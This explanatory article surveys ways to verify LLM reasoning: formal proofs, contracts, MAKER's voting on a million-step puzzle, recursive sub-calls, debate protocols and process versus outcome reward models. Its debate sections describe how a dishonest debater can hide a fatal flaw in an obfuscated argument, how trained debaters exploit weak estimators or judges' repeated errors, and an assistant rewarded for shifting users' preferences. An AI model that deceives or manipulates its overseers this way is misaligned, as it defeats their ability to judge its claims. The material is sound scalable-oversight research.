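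Alex Townsend, another mathematician, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, since readers could have started with results that were already formally proved. Kevin Buzzard, who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant, but only one had a formal proof. A formal proof doesn't make a result new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out, so experts still have to judge that.

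Formalising a major result takes less time than we might expect. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* cites OpenAI's figures for Navier–Stokes of about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. However, the formal version was not a faithful translation of the paper.

### Rules and contracts

A program can check many steps without a proof by applying a fixed rule to the intermediate result. For example, it can recalculate a sum or substitute x = 14 into an equation. Gull and colleagues' arithmetic checker for engineering answers works this way. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies rule-based verdicts to process reward models for structured reasoning.

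A program can also check whether a result has the right form. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat (2026) builds programs from ten small operations, some of which use a language model. Each operation has declared input and output types and a *contract* that its output must satisfy. For example, a request to use a tool must name an existing tool and supply the right kinds of values, and a list of tasks must respect their declared order.

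Some contracts are *deterministic*, meaning a program can fully check the property. For example, one operation expands abbreviations and other terms using a fixed dictionary. A language model decides what to expand, and a program confirms that every added phrase is in the dictionary and that nothing from the original is missing. *Empirical* contracts can detect some bad outputs, such as a task list that doesn't cover the user's request, but an output that passes may still be wrong.

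Bhat is particularly strict about text that enters the program, requiring every text field to be an exact copy of part of the source. If a model had to extract the fraction from our algebra problem under this rule, it could not return 3/5, because the question contains only 2/5. The rule wouldn't catch the later multiplication error, or a number copied exactly from the wrong place.

Bhat, of CoreThink AI, reports that models of about 30 billion parameters using this method beat reinforcement learning at the same budget by an average of 27.8 percentage points across a programming benchmark and a tool-use benchmark. That result doesn't show how much the contracts contribute. When Bhat kept the type rules but replaced the guided program search with random sampling, the median score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%, so types alone were not enough.

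### Which subjects formal checks can reach

Formal checking works best where the premises are explicit and the terms have exact definitions, as in algebra, program code and artificial logic puzzles. Within mathematics, it also depends on what people have already formalised. Problems for the Lean project's leaderboard should mostly be possible to state with definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, plus perhaps a page of extra setup. In a field that Mathlib barely covers, someone must first write the definitions, and each new definition can introduce a translation error.

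Legal and medical reasoning is harder to check with these tools. Only 15% of VeriCoT's tax-law chains passed, a lower share than in biomedicine, even though a statute may look like a list of rules. Summaries and open-ended writing often have no exact condition to check, and Bhat makes no claims about such tasks.

A solver also can't represent partial support, as a probabilistic entailment score can for the claim about Sarah's evening run. It will reject that step unless we add a false premise, such as "anyone who stretches in running shoes at sunset is going for a run".

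## When does splitting a task into sub-tasks make the result more reliable?

Most of the checks so far start from an answer a model has already written. A developer can also divide the task beforehand and give each part to a separate model call, as Bhat does with small operations. But every extra call is another chance to fail. If each of 100 sub-tasks succeeds 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, all 100 succeed only 37% of the time. With 1,000 sub-tasks, the figure is 0.004%.

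A single long answer has much the same weakness, because it also contains many steps that can go wrong. But separate sub-tasks let the developer check or repeat each part before anything else depends on it. Suppose a verifier catches nine in ten wrong results and never rejects a right one, and the developer reruns whatever it rejects. Here is the chance that an accepted result contains no error, depending on where the developer uses the verifier:

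| Number of sub-tasks | No check | One check at the end | Check after each sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 85% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 36% |

With 100 sub-tasks, the two kinds of check give similar accuracy. But checking at the end means running the whole task 2.3 times on average, while checking each sub-task means rerunning about 1% of them and calling the verifier many more times. With 1,000 sub-tasks, a check at the end is almost useless, because nearly every complete run contains an error and the verifier passes one in ten runs with errors.

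### One call per move

Often no verifier is available, but the developer can repeat a sub-task and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with their system MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 with 20 disks.

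In earlier experiments that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (six disks take only 63 moves). With more disks, their success rate fell to zero.

MAKER makes a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-part strategy:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
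- Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call, which doesn't see the rest of the history. In the fraction problem, hiding the question from a later call could make it impossible to notice a miscopied 3/5. Hiding the earlier history does no harm in this puzzle, because the position and the previous move are enough to choose the next move. A wrong position would still spoil every move after it.

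To prevent that, MAKER samples several replies for each move and counts them as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

### Why a small lead is enough

Let p be the chance that a single reply is right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies give the same answer. The vote is then a race between two answers, known as the gambler's ruin problem.

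Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and suppose it contains b wrong votes and therefore b + k right ones. Its probability is pᵇ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵇ. Now swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᵏpᵇ. Whatever b is, the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such mirror image, so these are also the overall odds in favour of the right answer. As a probability, that is

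P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote, so with independent steps

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For p = 0.99 and a million steps, the formulas give:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
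| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same overall reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step also needs few votes, on average about k/(2p − 1), or 4.1 for k = 4.

The same theory implies that sub-tasks should be very small. If each call had to make 1,000 moves, two replies would hardly ever match in full, so the vote would take an enormous number of samples. By the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as making one move per call, for p = 0.99 and a 90% chance of finishing a million moves. However, that comparison assumes the developer can only vote on whole replies. A short program can check Towers of Hanoi moves, so a developer could use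 one to keep the correct beginning of a long reply and continue from there.

### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated several models' error rates on samples of single moves. Relatively small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced ones, so the team chose gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. By their estimate, this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. They set k to 3, which required at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million overall. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

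MAKER also treats a reply as suspect if it breaks the required format or exceeds 750 tokens, and replaces it with a new sample before the vote. When gpt-4.1-mini wrote more than about 700 tokens for one move, it was wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one time in a thousand for shorter replies. In one long reply, the model missed that the smallest disk was on top of the second-smallest. It found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and went back and forth until it ran out of tokens.

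Discarding long replies hardly changed the average error rate because they were rare, but it reduced errors that recur on the same move. If errors were independent, at most one or two of the million moves should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The actual number was much higher when the researchers allowed long replies and used a program to repair bad formatting, and it fell when they discarded long or badly formatted replies.

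Some recurring errors remained. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong replies, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg, number 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. But it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so these replies counted as two different wrong answers, which presumably helped the right answer get ahead.

### When voting fails

Like self-consistency, MAKER's voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a reply is right with probability 0.4 and all the wrong replies are the same, the right answer wins just 23% of the time with k = 3. Since one wrong move makes the whole run fail, a run with a single step like this will usually fail even if the other million steps are right.

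An average error rate doesn't show whether a task contains errors that voting can't fix. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on every move, or it might always fail on the same thousandth of the moves. Voting can fix only the first kind of error. Meyerson and colleagues tested for the second kind by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. For tasks where the same errors recur, they suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models.

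A more serious limitation is that people supplied both the division into moves and the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues did this on purpose, to test how reliably models execute a plan separately from how well they devise one. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. The run is good evidence that a cheap model can follow a known procedure for a million steps, but it provides little evidence about tasks where someone still has to find the procedure.

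### When the model has to make the plan

If a model divides up the task, it can also make a bad plan or combine the results incorrectly. In the fraction problem, a poor plan might give one call the sentence about the denominator and ask another for "a fraction equal to 2/5". The second call could reply "2/5", and the program would report a numerator of 2. Both calls would have answered their own question correctly, but neither was asked to satisfy both conditions. Repeating the calls and voting would not correct the error.

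Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version of MAKER on the multiplication of large numbers. One set of calls proposes ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, each with a rule for combining the answers, and other calls vote on the proposals. The system splits the smaller problems in the same way, up to a fixed depth, and then solves them. Further calls combine the results, again with a vote. Planning and combining thus have their own error correction. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model alone solved fewer in both cases. Meyerson and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Multiplication also suits this method well, since there are well-known ways to break it up.

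In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) leave the plan entirely to the model. Their system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment instead of giving it directly to the model. The model receives only a short description of the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on any of them. The code can make these calls in a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of them. At greater *recursion depths*, the called models can split their own pieces further.

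They tested this on four kinds of task with very long inputs. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about a collection of program files. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling almost every entry in a long list and adding up the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires finding pairs of entries that meet a condition. These are the scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls:

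| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the whole prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a variable, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Sub-calls, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Sub-calls, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Sub-calls, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Splitting the task accounts for only part of these gains. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where some or all of the inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read at once, most of the improvement came from letting it search the text with code. Adding sub-calls made little further difference. Sub-calls helped more on the two OOLONG tasks, where the model has to read nearly every entry and can handle many of them separately.

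Sub-calls sometimes made the results worse. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, an open model, its CodeQA score was 66.0 without sub-calls and 56.0 with them, while the average cost per question rose from $0.18 to $0.92. GPT-5's score on the same task fell from 66.0 to 58.0 between recursion depths 2 and 3. Small differences may be due to chance, since this test used only 50 OOLONG tasks and 20 OOLONG-Pairs tasks. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when it could read the documents from a file, higher than the recursive approach at any depth, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

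The scores measure only final answers, so they don't show whether an error came from the plan, a sub-call or the way the results were combined. OOLONG-Pairs does illustrate how much depends on the plan. Suppose a model splits a list of 1,000 entries into ten blocks of 100 and uses a sub-call to find the matching pairs in each block. The list has 499,500 possible pairs, but only 49,500 of them lie within a single block, so even perfect sub-calls would miss any matches among the other 90%. A better program would use sub-calls to label each entry, then compare the labels across the whole list.

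Training can make models better at splitting up tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that had done poorly with this method, on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up tasks from other domains. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

In all these experiments, a model could usually answer each sub-question, and nobody was trying to mislead anyone. Without those two advantages, splitting up a claim can make an error harder to find.

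The problem came up in research on *debate*, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters defend opposing answers. They break the disputed claim into smaller claims, choose one to argue about, and repeat this until they reach a claim that a human judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested the method with people as debaters, mainly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

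If an argument needs all of its 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, but nobody knows which, the best estimate is that each step is 99% likely to be right. Multiplying these probabilities gives 37%, but the steps aren't independent, and the true probability that all 100 are right is zero. The step scores are still perfectly calibrated, since 99 of the 100 steps are right. A verifier that is slightly unsure of each step could give the same scores to an argument with no errors.

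Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, pick some claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The assertions "A" and "if A, then F" together entail F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (Logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false.) Someone who can't settle A can't tell which assertion is wrong. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain claim. That gives four assertions, one of which is false. After seven rounds there are 128, still with only one false, and each is 99.2% likely to be true. A checker that tests whether each claim follows from the two below it will find nothing wrong, because every inference is valid and the error is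 in one of the 128 starting assertions.

Factoring is a more concrete example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a quick test proves isn't prime, although nobody has published its factors. A debater claiming that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but identifying a false one would be a step towards factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

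Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so it means little that nobody has found one. Their physics arguments were harder to expose because they looked like the arguments an honest debater would give.

### Why checking the sub-claims separately isn't enough

With only 100 steps, a verifier that can decide each one should check them all. If exactly one step is wrong, checking 20 at random will miss it 80% of the time.

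People can't always check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. Researchers proposed debate for this situation, hoping that the debaters would lead the judge to the few steps that matter, but a debater can point out an error only if it knows where the error is.

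The verifier may also be unable to decide a sub-claim at all. If a careful model is asked whether a certain range contains a factor of RSA-2048, it will answer that the range very probably doesn't, even for the range that does. Sampling more answers won't help, because they will all agree. MAKER's condition that the right answer be the most likely one therefore fails at the step that should find the factor.

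Distrusting every long argument that depends on all its steps would exclude many honest ones. In one physics example, the honest argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. We also can't reject an argument for differing from the way the debater reached the conclusion, because an honest expert who relies on intuition has to construct a separate, explicit argument for the judge too.

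They conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for us to find any error, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many errors. Their evidence is worked examples and debates between people. They give no figure for how often obfuscation succeeds, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So it is still unclear how often AI systems would produce obfuscated arguments, or how often other systems would fail to find their flaws.

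### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to make the debaters write out the entire argument. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) avoids the problem this way. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge needs to see only a small part of the argument.

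Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing what the opponent has to do. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to point to the faulty sub-claim. In their version, the opponent is an *estimator*, who only has to give reasonable probabilities. The other debater, the *prover*, then has to find a mistake in those probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
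2. The prover declares that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program draws a set of answers from these probabilities, works out what they imply for the original claim, and compares this with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover declared, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
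5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that claim.
6. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start for agreeing with an answer drawn from the estimator's first probability. In the later rounds, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise from one round to the next.

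Suppose the prover presents the obfuscated argument with one unknown error in 100 steps. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 0.99, and adds that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. The prover can instead choose a step and declare that 0.99 is too low. If the judge finds the step true, which happens 99 times in 100, the prover gains 0.01. If the judge finds it false, the prover loses 0.99. The dishonest prover's average gain is therefore 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, even though the estimator never found the error.

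### The theorem and its stability condition

An honest prover needs an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on any of its sub-claims. Suppose we replace the correct answers to the sub-claims with random answers, each wrong with probability at most ε. The split into sub-claims is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when in fact two-thirds do. To overturn the claim, someone would have to reverse a quarter of the favourable studies. If a random quarter of them turn out to be wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the majority disappears for certain, so ρ = 4. This holds for 30 studies or 3,000. In contrast, a conclusion that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, because errors with a probability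 of 1% each can be arranged so that one step is always wrong. (In Adams and Levine's telephone survey, the claim about at least 600 Democrats has ρ = 629/30, or about 21.)

The theorem has two parts, for a debate that splits claims d times:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, except on a share γ of questions, the prover can answer every sub-claim, and that, with the same exception rate, the split is ρ-stable. Then an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, on at least 1 − 2γ of questions.
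- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. The margin η can be as small as we like, but a smaller margin needs a larger estimator.

A prover that answers 70% of questions correctly can therefore earn at most 70% of the amount guaranteed to an honest prover, plus η. The soundness part doesn't require stability, so if an argument is unstable, a prover may lose the debate when defending a true claim but still can't profit on average from defending a false one.

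From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive that training in which the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can leads, at equilibrium, to a prover that answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This result relies on the strict assumption that stability and the prover's ability to answer the sub-claims each fail on at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, which is one in 25,600 when ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01.

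An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

### What the protocol leaves unsolved

The protocol can't distinguish a true argument from a false one if both are unstable, so it is designed to reject both. This is cautious, but it excludes some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wanted to save. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. If we split a 128-line proof in half seven times, each split has ρ = 2, and the guaranteed payoff is only 1/256. That is no better than following random branches, which would reach a single faulty line once in 128 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require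 Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

The estimator may also be hard to build. The bound on its size includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few sub-claims. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, and nobody could run it in practice. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to find it.

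The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the wrong side can still win a particular debate. The guarantee also depends on the human judgements at the lowest level. If people make the same mistake repeatedly, the debaters will learn to exploit it, and nothing in the protocol prevents this.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the two roles. They used separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of the human judge. They report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that larger models alone wouldn't solve this, because ordinary training methods may be unable to reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

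That gap between existence and training is real, but this experiment doesn't show how large it is for capable models. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to write a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it on the judge's labels for individual sub-claims instead of the protocol's own payoffs. They assumed the judge could label all these sub-claims, so their test left out the claims nobody can settle, which are the reason for having an estimator.

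## Does rewarding steps train better models than rewarding final answers?

A verdict on a step can go to a reader, or to a program that decides whether to accept the step. A developer can also use it to train the model that wrote the step. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes solutions, a verifier gives them a score called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to write high-scoring solutions more often. The reward can depend on the final answer, on each step, or on both.

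In published comparisons, rewarding steps usually makes the written reasoning sounder, as long as the model can't get high scores for unsound steps. The effect on final answers varies more, from small in some experiments to large in others.

### How developers make a process reward model

Developers build a PRM by training an ordinary language model on solutions with a label for each step. The labels can come from people, repeated attempts to finish the solution, a stronger model or a program.

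Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution to a MATH problem as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. Candidates first labelled 30 test questions, and the researchers kept those who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The final training set covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions have wrong answers, because the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current PRM had scored highly. Each of these contained a mistake that the PRM had missed, so labelling it was more useful for training than labelling a solution with an obvious mistake. In a simulation with machine-generated labels, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

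The labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one method. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a full reference solution. In both cases people judged the steps while knowing the answer. Knowing the answer badly swayed language-model verifiers in Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment, though it may sway people less.

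Human labels are expensive, so many developers score steps automatically. A program cuts a solution off after a certain step, has a model finish it several times, and records the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This requires only one reference answer per problem. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its scorer to predict these shares directly, whereas human labels would be 0 or 1. The method takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution with eight attempts per step needs 80 extra completions. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids most of this computation by training a scorer on final answers, applying it to partial solutions, and labelling a step as an error if the score drops sharply at that step.

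After the last token of each step, the PRM predicts one more token that stands for the step's label, and training makes the correct label more probable. The trained PRM can score every step in one pass over the solution. An ORM makes a prediction at every token, and its training target is always whether the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the ORM's prediction at the last token as the solution's score.

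### Why counting successes measures promise

The share of successful attempts measures how promising a step is for the model that finishes the solution, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Here are three lines that might occur in the fraction problem, with invented results for a weak model that tries to finish the solution eight times from each:

| Line | Correct? | Attempts that reach 14 | Label |
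|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| −x = 14 | No, it should be −x = −14 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| If x is a whole number, 3x − 7 must be a multiple of 5 | Yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The false line has a high label because it leads the model to predict a positive numerator, so the model often drops the minus sign and writes x = 14. The remark about multiples of 5 is true, but it leads the weak model into a search that it rarely finishes. If the developer counts lines with labels above one half as correct, the PRM will learn to accept the sign error and reject the true remark. If the developer counts a line as correct after a single success, the PRM will learn to accept all three lines.

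A stronger model might succeed in all eight attempts from the third line, so the same line would get a different label. The label also depends on chance. On a hard problem, a sound step may lead to the right answer only 10% of the time, in which case there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail.

Promise is useful for deciding which of several partial solutions to continue. But a developer who rewards it in training will sometimes reward a mistake because it is easy to recover from.

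### The comparison of 2022

Developers use a trained PRM in two ways. They can sample many solutions from a model, score them and keep the best, which leaves the model unchanged, or they can train the model with the scores as rewards. Uesato and colleagues tried both on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter language model.

One version of the model learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Another version imitated the dataset's human-written solutions, which the researchers count as process supervision because the model copies every step. The researchers also trained ORMs on final answers and a PRM on human labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions. To measure soundness, annotators checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system.

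| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
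| Imitation, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the models get almost the same share of answers wrong, but the one that learned only from final answers makes many more faulty steps. Its fault rate is 7.9%, compared with 4.8% for the other model, if both annotators have to mark a fault, and 31.7% compared with 18.0% if one is enough. Some of the faults are slight. For example, one solution gets the arithmetic right but says that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

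The last four rows are too close to rank, and they show that an ORM did as well as a PRM. This is surprising because the ORM's training labels didn't mark which steps were correct. Even so, its predictions for each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, and matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally, so the ORM learned to check steps. They also warn that this result may be specific to school mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

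### The comparison of 2023

Lightman and colleagues used much more human feedback, harder problems and a stronger model, built on GPT-4. They did no reinforcement learning. A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and a reward model picked one. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

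On recent exam questions that the models couldn't have seen in training, each method chose from 100 solutions:

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

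The large PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of the labels. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again produced the best results. Among the ORMs, one trained on the large PRM's overall judgment of each solution beat one trained on final answers, since checking only the final answer also credits solutions that are right by luck.

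Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage by *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused its success or failure. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that one more is wrong provides little information, much less than learning that its first five steps are right and its sixth is wrong. They also think their results are compatible with the earlier ones, because in their data a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. They measured whether the chosen solution's final answer was right, but not how often the PRM's right answers had faulty steps.

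Both teams also expected process supervision to be safer. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction, which gives it an incentive to change users' preferences so they are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its own merits, an action gets no reward for later changes in what users want. That argument doesn't apply to labels made by counting successes, because they depend entirely on outcomes, and a PRM trained on them spreads an outcome reward over the steps.

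Lightman and colleagues left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. Developers have since made much larger gains by training that model directly, mostly with rewards for final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition, measured with one solution per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training, which used no step labels.

### A theorem about outcome data

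*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. The proof treats a solution as H steps. At each step the model is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and earns a reward that depends on both. The learner sees all H rewards under process supervision, but only their sum under outcome supervision. In both cases, it learns from a fixed set of solutions written by an older model.

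Their method for outcome data is to look for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The learner then treats these estimates as if they were real step rewards. If N is the number of recorded solutions, the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any new model π

|estimated average reward of π − true average reward of π| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

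Here M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. By this bound, halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. A polynomial number of solutions can therefore still be large, although the bound may be pessimistic.

C measures *coverage*. It is the largest value, over all states and actions, of how often the new model reaches that state and takes that action, divided by how often the old model did. If the new model takes a step that the old one never took, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

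Comparing the models on single steps is enough for the bound, which is surprising because outcome data describes whole solutions. The ratio between how often each model writes a whole solution can be far larger than the ratio for a single step. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the old model chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The new model takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one, but it writes its complete solution 2²⁰, or about a million, times as often.

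A small example shows why the step ratio suffices. A solution begins with step A or B, reaches the same state either way, and ends with step X or Y. The data contains three of the four routes:

| | Ends with X | Ends with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Begins with B | 0.6 | not in the data |

Switching from A to B lowers the total by 0.3, so the missing total must be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The learner can work out the value of an untried route because it has seen each of the route's steps in other routes. It can't determine the reward of A alone, since adding 0.1 to both A and B and subtracting 0.1 from both X and Y would leave every total the same. That doesn't matter, because every route contains one step from each pair.

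The proof extends this idea to noisy data and many steps. Errors in the estimated rewards might cancel in the old model's solutions but add up in the new model's. What happens after the old model reaches a state doesn't depend on how it got there. So if the errors before a commonly visited state varied a lot between routes, the errors after it couldn't cancel them all, and some totals would be visibly wrong. When the errors in the totals are small, the error up to each commonly visited state must therefore be nearly constant, and so must the error after it. The new model reaches the states that the old model rarely visited at most C times as often as the old model did, so most of its solutions pass only through states where these errors are nearly constant.

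### What the theorem leaves out

The example depends on two routes meeting in the same state. For a language model, the state is normally all the text so far, so "X after A" and "X after B" are different states and the routes never meet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on people's preferences between answers. They write that when tokens are the actions, the ratio for steps essentially becomes the ratio for whole solutions. The standard guarantees for process supervision depend on the same ratio, so the comparison between process and outcome supervision still formally holds. However, neither guarantee is then very useful.

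The theorem also concerns only the total reward. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the solution with two cancelling sign errors earns the full reward, and the theorem does not imply that outcome data could reveal which of its steps were unsound. Training a model to produce sound steps requires some information about the steps themselves.

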